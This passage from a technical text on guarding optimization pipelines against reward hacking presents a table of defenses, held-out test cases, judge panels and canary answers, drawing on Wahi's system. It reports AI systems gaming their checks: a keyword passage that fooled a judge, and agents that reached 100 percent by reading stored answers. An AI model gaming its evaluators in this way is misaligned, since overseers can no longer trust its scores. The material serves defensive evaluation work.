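Several defenses have a version for each method, but they don't all provide the same guarantee. The table adapts Wahi's comparison.

| Defense | Weight updates | Selection | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use several judges | Train on a cautious combined reward | Rank candidates by a cautious combined score | Have a panel rate the outputs of each prompt |
| Limit optimization | KL penalty or early stopping | Fewer candidates or softer selection | Edit limits, plus tests of behavior |
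| Enforce fixed requirements | Constraints during training | Remove candidates that break a rule | Reject prompts that break a rule |
| Hold out evidence | Keep test cases out of training and checkpoint choice | Keep them out of the choice of n | Keep them away from the prompt optimizer |

In a combined pipeline, the final test needs held-out cases that influenced no earlier stage. If developers use the cases to choose n and later train on the selected answers, the cases are no longer independent evidence about the trained model. The test also needs enough cases, and many of the held-out sets in Wahi's production system had only four to eight.

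New cases and new judges detect different problems. New cases can reveal a prompt that has memorized old answers, but if the same judge scores them, a trick that exploits that judge, such as the keyword passage in Wahi's contract-analysis system, will still work. A panel of judges makes it harder to exploit one judge's quirk, but all of them may favor long answers, and repeated optimization can find such shared errors. At least one judge should therefore take no part in the optimization.

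Developers also need a rule for handling conflicting evidence. Wahi's production system kept a prompt change only if the pass rate on the training cases didn't fall. Six of the thirteen changes the system blocked or reversed had passed the fixed checks and the AI reviewer and failed only this test. But that pass rate is the proxy reward, so the test wouldn't catch an exploit that raises it. The rule should also require that the outside judge's scores on the held-out cases don't fall.

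Wahi also recommends canaries, which are test cases whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that works out its own answers should fail them, so a pass suggests it has seen the answer key. In one suite of 47 contracts, agents scored 100 percent by reading stored answers and 68 percent once they lost access. A canary can expose that kind of leak but wouldn't catch the keyword trick.

Full tests use a lot of compute. In one 100-case run, testing used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures, writing the change and reviewing it used about 15,000. After every step, developers can run checks that use less compute, but they still need to test the finished pipeline. If that test finds an exploit after distillation, deleting the prompt won't remove it, and developers need records of the prompts, judges, rejected candidates and training data to find where it entered.
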